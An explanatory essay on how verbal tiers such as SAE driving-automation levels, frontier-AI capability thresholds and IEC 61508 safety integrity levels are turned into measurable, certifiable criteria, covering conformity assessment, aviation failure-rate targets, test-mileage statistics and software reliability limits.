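# Turning Verbal Autonomy and Capability Tiers into Certifiable Numbers

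## From a verbal tier to a certified number

"Level 3 automated driving" is one category on a scale that runs from Level 0, where a human does all the driving, to Level 5, where a machine can drive wherever a human could. SAE International, an engineers' association that writes vehicle standards, maintains the scale, and carmakers and lawmakers in many countries use its level names. Level 3 is a tier, meaning one of an ordered set of categories defined in words. Other fields also use tiers, and eventually someone wants proof that a particular car, building or computer program belongs in the tier its owner claims. Standards bodies, regulators and often the makers themselves have to turn the words into criteria that an inspector can measure.

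Biosafety levels grade laboratories that handle microbes, from ordinary teaching rooms up to sealed suites for the deadliest viruses. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features. The newest tier systems come from companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), sets capability levels at which stronger security and tighter release controls become necessary.

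An inspector asked to certify a car as Level 3 must decide what to measure. According to the short description in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a Level 3 system drives "under defined conditions", and a human has to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction of the vehicle. FAME's *Level 3* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, gives the previous edition's more detailed wording. Under that wording, the system performs the whole task of driving, on a sustained basis, within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds and weather it was designed for). A person stays ready as a fallback, notices requests to intervene and certain vehicle failures, and "will respond appropriately".

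An inspector can measure some of this. A track test shows whether the car keeps its lane and stops for an obstacle, and a stopwatch gives the time between the alert and the human's hands reaching the wheel. "Appropriately" is harder to measure because it describes the behavior of a person who won't be at the test. The inspector could time forty volunteers in a simulator, but those would be the reaction times of people who know they are in a study. Someone would also still have to decide how many seconds is too many, since "appropriately" doesn't specify a limit.

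### The six steps

Getting from the word to a certificate takes six steps, and each has its own way of going wrong.

1. Define the tier. If the wording is loose, two competent people will put the same system on different rungs.
2. Choose the measurand, the quantity that the test actually measures. It is often a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly, and a system can do well on the stand-in while lacking the property.
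3. Design the test. Its conditions may be kinder than the real ones, or the maker may tune the system to pass it.
4. Fix the cut-off, the value of the measurand at which a system counts as being in the tier. A number that a committee picked for convenience looks just as precise as one with evidence behind it.
5. Have someone check the result. The checker may lack skill, access or freedom from the maker's influence.
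6. Attach a consequence, such as permission to sell or a duty to add safeguards. Without one the certificate changes little, and with a heavy one everybody involved has a reason to shade the earlier steps.

The word "measurand" comes from metrology, the science of measurement, and its meaning has shifted. A presentation hosted by the measurement confederation IMEKO gives the current official definition as the "quantity intended to be measured". In a note to the entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, the committee that keeps the vocabulary warns that the quantity being measured may not be the intended one. In its example, an engineer wants the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C and the rod has expanded slightly, so the engineer has to correct the measured length. For verbal tiers, it is more useful to keep "measurand" for what the test actually measures, because most of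 the trouble comes from the gap between that and what people wanted to know. Physics provides the correction for the rod, but no comparable formula converts a volunteer's reaction time in a simulator into a tired commuter's on a motorway.

A poor choice at this point undermines every later step, however careful the laboratory is. In *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, Lisa Carnahan and Amy Phelps (2018) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is confidence that the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers only the cord and not the heating element is not enough, even if the cord is measured perfectly.

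A descriptive category can gain legal force long after it is defined. SAE notes that its document is a taxonomy and "not a safety standard", but in 2026 China published the final text of its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Once a government attaches legal duties to a descriptive category, somebody has to supply the measurands, tests and cut-offs it lacked.

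### Ranks and units

Tiers usually carry numerals, which makes them look more like measurements than they are. In the early 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales into four kinds. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, which reproduces a later version of his scheme, gives examples of each. The numbers on football players' shirts are nominal because they only tell players apart. The hardness of minerals is ordinal because the scale ranks minerals without giving the amount by which one is harder than another. Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale. Its units are equal, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it has a true zero, so 20 kelvins is twice as hot as 10.

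Driving levels are ordinal. Level 4 is above Level 3 and Level 3 is above Level 2, but the definitions don't make the two gaps the same size. Comparisons of average levels can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. If one fleet has two cars at Level 1 and one at Level 4, and another has two at Level 2 and one at Level 3, the averages are 2 and about 2.3, so the second fleet seems more automated. Renaming Level 4 "Level 10" keeps the order and changes no car, but it raises the first fleet's average to 4, so the first fleet now seems more automated. The medians are still 1 and 2 because a median depends only on order.

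So an average of tiers, or a claim that a product has moved up "half a level", means nothing until someone has linked the tiers to a quantity with units. Under the definition of measurement in the IMEKO presentation, nominal properties such as a two-letter country code cannot be measured at all.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that people who use Stevens's scheme ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. They especially disliked its use in designing statistical software. Their objection concerns how analysts should treat data, and it doesn't justify the averages above, which switched order because of a name.

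### What a system is for, and how well it works

The SAE levels sort systems by which parts of the driving belong to the human and which to the machine. SAE specifies that these are expected roles, set by the system's design. Contrary to what most people assume, they don't necessarily reflect what the human or machine actually does. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 feature that holds speed and distance) and stops watching the road still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it.

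A system's level also doesn't depend on how well it drives. Two systems designed to drive unsupervised on the same motorways, with a human as fallback, are both Level 3, even if one brakes smoothly and the other hits a barrier every week. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the vehicle, so the same car can be at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway. An inspector who confirms the level from the design documents has established how the driving tasks are divided between human and system, but the crash rate needs a separate measurand.

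Standards writers face a related choice between performance and design standards, which Carnahan and Phelps illustrate with a water pipe. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard might instead require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it would withstand the pressure. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave room for better products.

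Testing performance rather than design is good advice for pipes, where the test is easy because inspectors can raise the pressure and see whether the pipe bursts. For a car or a high-containment laboratory, the performance that matters most is the absence of rare disasters, and inspectors can learn very little about those from an afternoon of testing. They therefore have a strong reason to go back to checking design features, which they can see, and to hope that those features produce the performance.

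### Limits on compute, on capability and on risk

Limits for AI models fall into three kinds, depending on the quantity being measured. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) arranges them by how far each is from the harm people care about.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can forecast this number early and measure it fairly easily, but it is only a distant proxy for harm. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, points out that such a limit can miss small models with dangerous abilities and overload evaluators with large harmless ones. The brief concludes that compute should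 serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires specified safeguards or decisions. The Forum gives the example of a model that can give clear instructions for making highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Capability is closer to the harm, but the harm also depends on how many people would want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A model offered as a free download poses a quite different risk from the same model behind a monitored online service, even though its capability is the same.

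A risk threshold sets a limit in terms of the probability and severity of harm. In a template from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Because risk thresholds share a common unit, a regulator can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same expected number of deaths, whereas capability thresholds for the two may correspond to very different levels of risk without anyone noticing.

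A limit on risk depends on estimates of AI risk, and Koessler and colleagues call current estimates "highly unreliable". They also concede that such a limit gives a company an incentive to produce a low figure. But a limit fixed in advance stops the company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. As a compromise, they recommend that the company use its risk threshold to set a capability threshold, and base decisions about training and release mainly on the capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk is tolerable, then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm, and uses it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would be too high.

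This seems right, but it still relies on the unreliable estimate. Someone now makes that estimate when setting the capability threshold instead of when deciding on a release, so there is at least less pressure to get a product out. The 2024 paper also found that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was, so even this estimate was largely missing.

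A threshold's name may not match what it limits. Koessler and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 2023 framework used the phrase "risk thresholds" for limits on capability. The Forum also lists outcome-based thresholds, which start from an intolerable outcome and a set of scenarios leading to it, and depend on whether a model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks.

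### Who vouches for the result

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) supplies the vocabulary for checking and defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Slides from NIST break it into four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and will this still be true next week?

Testing, inspection and auditing help establish whether an object meets its requirements. Testing determines characteristics of the object by a set procedure. Inspection examines the object and compares it with detailed requirements or, where the inspector uses professional judgement, with general ones. An audit gathers information and evaluates objectively how far the object meets the requirements. Because inspection allows general requirements, a body can certify a system against a phrase with no number in it, and the certificate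 is then only as reliable as the inspector's judgement.

A test report is not yet a certificate. Someone has to review the evidence, decide, and issue a statement that the object meets the requirements, which ISO/IEC call an attestation. What they call it more specifically depends on who issues it:

| Party | Who it is | Name of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| First | The maker or provider | Declaration (self-declaration) |
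| Second | Someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer or a regulator | No special term |
| Third | A body independent of the provider and with no user's interest | Certification |

Two entries here differ from ordinary usage. Regulators who protect consumers count as a second party, along with purchasers, although most people would call a government's approval a certification, and Carnahan and Phelps write of federal "certification programs". A consultant who acts for the maker and under the maker's control still counts as a first party, so when a company announces that outsiders tested its product, it matters who controlled them.

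Carnahan and Phelps describe self-declaration as the usual choice when a failure would do little damage, when penalties for bad products are adequate, or when bad products can be pulled off the market. For children's products, by contrast, US rules call for independent testing, and the regulator adds penalties, market checks and recalls. Testing and certifying bodies can themselves be accredited, which means a third party attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. Accreditation doesn't remove the financial interest that, according to the NIST slides, independent assessors have in the assessment itself.

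ISO/IEC also distinguish verification from validation, which a certificate can conflate. Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, for instance that a car completed a given set of test runs, while validation confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. Buyers and regulators mostly care about the future, so they often rely on validation, the weaker of the two.

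Surveillance means repeating the assessment over time to keep the statement valid. The body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it if the object no longer meets the requirements. The US Federal Communications Commission requires certifiers of radio transmitters to take samples from suppliers or the market, test them again and report every year. A copper pipe changes little after the laboratory tests it, but a car or an AI model can receive new software the day after it is certified, and whether the old result still applies depends on what changed.

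## Tiers defined by failure rates, and how much testing they require

Some tiers have a number in their definition. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics and software, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each as a range of failure rates. This makes the meaning of "SIL 3" less open to dispute than a statement that a driver "will respond appropriately". Whether a particular system meets SIL 3 is still open to dispute, because someone has to show that it fails that rarely.

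The standard uses two measures. A valve that seals off a tank when the pressure gets too high sits idle most of the time, so engineers measure the probability that it fails when needed. A controller that holds a machine at a safe speed works constantly, so engineers count its dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from a chart by PR electronics, an instrument maker, and the risk reduction factors come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of slides from the 61508 Association.

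| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 10<sup>-3</sup> to 10<sup>-2</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-6</sup> | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 10<sup>-4</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> | 10<sup>-8</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1,000 to 10,000 |
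| SIL 4 | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The hourly rates are the per-demand probabilities divided by 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A level therefore allows about as many failures per year for a valve that has to work once a year as for a controller that runs continuously.

A hazard analysis determines which level a system needs. For a system that is usually idle, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the formula PFD = h/d, where PFD is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the rate of accidents the owner decides to tolerate, and d is the rate at which demands arise, which plant records can supply. Suppose the pressure in a tank gets too high once every two years, and the owner will accept a burst tank once in 10,000 years.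 Then h is 0.0001 per year, d is 0.5 per year and PFD is 0.0002, which is in the SIL 3 range. If the owner would accept a burst once in 1,000 years, SIL 2 would be enough.

Some analysts skip the arithmetic and use a qualitative method from Part 5 of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard, which relies on a matrix of how severe the hazardous event would be. Engineers may then have to hold a valve to a numerical failure rate that somebody chose by selecting verbal categories from the matrix.

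### Aviation's one in a billion

Aircraft regulators use words and numbers together. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classifies failures by their effects and sets an allowable likelihood for each class.

| Effect of the failure | Allowed likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | Probable | 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-3</sup> |
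| Major: significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10<sup>-9</sup> to 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10<sup>-9</sup> or less |

The bottom row is the "one in a billion" figure. According to the FAA's history, it originated with British regulators in the 1960s, who had to certify the supersonic airliner Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. They reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so its systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.

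That target applied to all the systems together, and checking it meant analyzing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results. The regulators found this impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

10<sup>-6</sup> × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers. *AMJ 25.1309*, the European counterpart of the FAA guidance, says the 100 was assumed "arbitrarily". The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different account, in which systems were causing four accidents per 10 million hours and the target of one was meant as an improvement.

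Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, calculated what the one-in-a-billion limit means for a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, or roughly 100 million flight hours in total, a type of failure at the limit has about a 10% chance of happening at least once. If all 100 assumed types of failure were at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes, so the limit is reassuring only if most types are much rarer than it allows.

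The FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit as "on the order of" one in a billion, because the data on component failures are imprecise. It is stricter about design, where generally no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. It also doesn't accept a low calculated probability if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Manufacturers reach such low figures by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts. In an example from the FAA guidance, a part fails once per million hours, and its backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having already failed unnoticed, so both fail together once per billion hours. A manufacturer can plausibly observe the two separate rates in service, but multiplying them works only if the failures are independent. If one in every hundred failures of the main part also destroyed the backup, the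 combined rate would be at least once per 100 million hours, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore expects separate studies of shared causes such as fires, burst tires and maintenance errors.

### How long a failure-free test has to last

The direct way to check a failure rate is to run the system and count. Suppose it fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of the other hours. The probability that it gets through n hours without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If that probability is only 5%, a system as bad as p would probably have failed during the test, and a clean run rules out such a system with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

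n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The same formula works with miles or demands instead of hours.

| Claim to support | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free test needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, per demand | 1 in 10 | 29 demands |
| SIL 4, per demand | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 demands |
| SIL 4, per hour | 1 in 100 million | 300 million hours |
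| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion | 3 billion hours |
| US reported road injuries | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| US road deaths | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |

Three billion hours is about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft that never landed would need 342 years.

Good systems often fail this test too. A system exactly at the limit would average three failures during the test. One with half the allowed failure rate would average 1.5 and have only a 22% chance of finishing with none. After one failure, the total test length needed to support the same claim rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

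The road figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They calculated that 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even if nobody died over that distance, the test would show only that the cars kill people no more often than human drivers do.

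More informative claims require far more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe (1.96/0.2)<sup>2</sup>, or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, a tester needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove cars safe by test-driving them before release.

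A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepted the arithmetic but asked why the test should use only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles takes 14 years. But a fleet that large is a product already on sale, so the public is taking part in the test. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it may not be possible to measure the cars' safety accurately until many are on the road.

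### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) cites the company's count of 841 fewer crashes.

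If the 841 crashes avoided are 82% of the expected human total, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 185. Chance alone could move a count of 185 up or down by about 27 (at 95% confidence), so the reduction is between 79% and 85%, provided the human benchmark is right.

Claims about deaths are much harder to support than claims about injuries, because statistical confidence depends on the number of events, and injury crashes are hundreds of times more common than fatal ones. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, that would support "no worse than the average human driver" with just under 95% confidence. With one death, supporting the same claim with 95% confidence would take about 435 million miles.

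Serious crashes look like a good proxy for deaths here. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer of them than human drivers do, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). For Waymo's cars to kill as many people per mile as human drivers do, each of their serious crashes would have to be about 20 times as deadly as a human driver's, which seems unlikely.

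The benchmark deserves more suspicion than the statistics. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles and its own cars about 0.7. Kalra and Paddock's national figure for human drivers is 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, which is barely worse than Waymo's rate. Comparing those two numbers would be unfair, because the national figure covers long stretches of quiet road, leaves out unreported injuries, and counts injured people instead of crashes. A fair comparison needs a different benchmark, but Waymo chose the one used here. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports even larger gaps for pedestrians and cyclists and calls the results promising but dependent on the method.

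An outside study also found a large gap. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes the study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that insurers fund. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Because two groups found differences this large, the choice of benchmark probably affects how large Waymo's advantage is more than whether it exists.

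### Software and very low failure rates

In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not show that software meets aviation's failure-rate figure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the fact that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and it seems to fail at random only because the inputs that trigger those faults arrive at random.

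The two NASA researchers assumed a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. At that rate, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement would still require far too much testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For software that handles ten inputs a second, the target probability is about 3 × 10<sup>-15</sup>. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the data and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take 340,000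 years of testing. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures.

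They also asked what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information about the program. They used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief, with a prior meant to represent complete ignorance. If the program has run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

So after a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a 0.1% chance of running a million more. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion first, or start with a strong belief that the program is good, in which case most of the confidence comes from that belief.

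Backups help software less than they help hardware. A developer can have several teams write the same program and combine the outputs by voting, but multiplying the versions' failure rates is again valid only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments the extra versions helped much less than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so where one team's program fails, another's is more likely to fail too.

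These arguments are about systems that act continuously, and they are much weaker for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that software receiving one input a day would take 1.3 years to test to the billion-flight target if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, compared with 1.1 million years for software receiving ten inputs a second. They set such slow systems aside because they usually don't count as real-time. An emergency shutdown system could be one of them. Its SIL 4 claim needs 30,000 failure-free demands, which a computer simulating one a minute would complete in three weeks.

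Computers have also become much faster since 1993. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. The remaining doubt is about the simulator and the program that judges whether each answer was right. They also complained that people cite them for a fixed limit of 10<sup>-4</sup> or 10<sup>-5</sup> failures per demand, which they never proposed. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

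### Certifying the process instead

When nobody can test software for long enough, certifiers look at how the developers made it. The FAA guidance accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems and lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead. This is a disciplined check that the requirements are complete and that the design meets them, with more rigor where a failure would do more damage.

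For software, the FAA points to DO-178C, the current edition of an industry standard. It grades software from Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. At Level A, the developers' tests have to show that each condition in each decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own. For a decision with three conditions, that takes at least four of the eight possible test cases. A certifier can check that the developers ran those cases, but running them all doesn't give a number of failures per hour.

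IEC 61508 likewise recommends stricter practices at higher levels. The *SIL Methodology Brochure* from ABB, an engineering company, explains that a safety system must meet the target failure rate as well as rules on its architecture and on "systematic capability", which concerns design faults. In practice, "SIL 3" therefore refers to a calculated failure rate for hardware, while for software it usually means that the developers followed the practices listed for that level. Littlewood and Strigini similarly describe aviation's one-in-a-billion requirement as "excluding software faults".

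A good development process gives only limited evidence of a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes out of five give a probability of 86%, and reaching 99.9% takes 998 successes in a row. "Success" here means that the software reached an ultra-low failure rate, which nobody could measure.

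The standards offer few guarantees of reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes DO-178C, which gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing when validating SIL 4 software, but elsewhere states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still didn't agree on what following the practices for a given SIL lets them claim. They also found little hard evidence that the practices work. For example, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that developers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

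Some engineers instead call for mathematical proofs about the software. A page by NASA's formal methods group argues that developers have "no choice" but to use these, the most rigorous methods available, because nobody can quantify a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, add that such proofs are practical only if the designers plan for them from the start. Proofs are valuable, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They expected better techniques to reduce errors in proofs, but not errors in the description.

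On the evidence so far, following a good process doesn't justify a claim of 10<sup>-9</sup>. Littlewood and Strigini later made a more promising suggestion. Good practice aims to remove faults altogether, so it is better evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no relevant faults at all. Suppose reviewers could justify being 90% sure that a program contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe. The chance that it ever causes one would then be at most 10%, however long the fleet flies, which matches the risk over a fleet's lifetime at a one-in-a-billion failure rate. But if the program did contain such a fault, every aircraft would carry it, and the 90% claim, unlike the one-in-a-billion claim, would put no limit on the failure rate. Reviewers would also need a record of how often similar programs had turned out to be free of such faults.

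Aviation has a long service record, and the FAA says it has kept the Concorde numbers because the safety achieved in service, with fail-safe design and engineering judgment alongside the calculations, remains acceptable. That record is good evidence for the overall approach, but it can't show how much the software process contributed. It is also most relevant to aircraft that closely resemble earlier ones. For software, Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of resemblance. Their example was an automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system, which moves an aircraft's control surfaces electronically. Both fly aircraft, but nobody could say how much a good record with one should raise confidence in the other.

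## Autonomy levels for cars, drones and AI agents

SAE's driving automation taxonomy, J3016, assigns levels by intended roles, not performance. A feature designed for Level 5 therefore doesn't automatically become Level 4 when it encounters a road it can't handle. SILs, by contrast, are ranges of failure rates, so a safety system that fails too often for SIL 3 drops to SIL 2.

Most autonomy scales for drones and AI agents also grade how tasks are divided between the human and the system. The designer chooses that division, so an inspector has very little to measure.

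### How J3016 divides the driving

SAE sorts driving features by who controls steering and speed, who watches the road and responds to events, who takes over when the system fails or is about to leave its operational design domain (the fallback), and whether that domain is limited.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
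| 1 | Shared | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 0 the car may still brake by itself to avoid a collision, because SAE counts only sustained control as automation. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, but not both. At Level 2 it controls both, and the driver has to keep watching because the system can't recognize or respond to some events.

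The biggest change comes at Level 3, where the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road but has to stay ready to take over. They must respond to obvious faults, such as a broken suspension, even if the system doesn't issue a request to take over. When the system does issue a request, it is supposed to give the person enough time to respond, though here too SAE doesn't specify a number of seconds.

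At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a car that drives itself only on motorways reaches the end of the motorway while the person inside is asleep, it stops in a reasonably safe place. Level 5 removes the limits on roads and weather, although the system may still stop in conditions that would stop a typical driver, such as a white-out or a flooded road.

A lower level can be harder to build than a higher one. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather needs far better technology. An accurate description of a feature therefore has to give its domain as well as its level. SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal" because it doesn't want people to read them as a ranking of merit or sophistication. They still have an order, since the machine never does less of the work at a higher level.

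### The maker's intent fixes the level

Under SAE J3016, the maker of an automated driving feature assigns the feature's level according to what it was designed to do, usually drawing on what the maker knows from development and testing. A heading in the document describes levels as "Assigned, Rather than Measured". According to SAE, nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify a feature's level.

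In 2016 this became official US policy. Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the Department of Transportation made manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration would review each manufacturer's choice and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

J3016 also sets no success rate for any level, and SAE adds that nobody should call a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for falling short of a level's definition.

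Evidence can still count against a label. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, described a driverless car that has to cross into the oncoming lane to get past a double-parked vehicle, so it contacts the operator's control center. The car is at Level 3 if someone there steers it around with a joystick, and at Level 4 if that person only sends instructions that the car carries out. A pedestrian would see the same maneuver in both cases. An inspector could determine the level by visiting the control center, but would be checking how the company had organized the work.

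### Two cars that behave alike

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles in the same city on the same day, and the human in each takes over once. The first is a prototype robotaxi that its maker intends to run with nobody on board, but for now a test driver sits behind the wheel. The second is a private car whose owner has switched on a feature that steers, brakes and stops at traffic lights, and has been told to supervise it.

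The first car is at Level 4 and the second at Level 2, though no recording of the two journeys would show the difference. SAE explicitly says it is "incorrect" to call a feature Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it, since the level depends on the intended production design.

Products like the second car are now common. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes-Benz is introducing a "point-to-point" system, which the company classes as driver assistance, in selected Californian cities in December 2026.

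The best-known dispute over such a label concerns Tesla, which told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-street version of its "Full Self-Driving" software was Level 2 because a driver had to supervise it. That kept the software outside the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles, which start at Level 3 and require permits and crash reports. Critics pointed out that Tesla had publicly promised a car that would need no driver. They argued that the software was a Level 4 or 5 feature still being tested, with Tesla's customers as the test drivers. In early 2022 the department told Tesla that it was reconsidering its acceptance of the Level 2 label.

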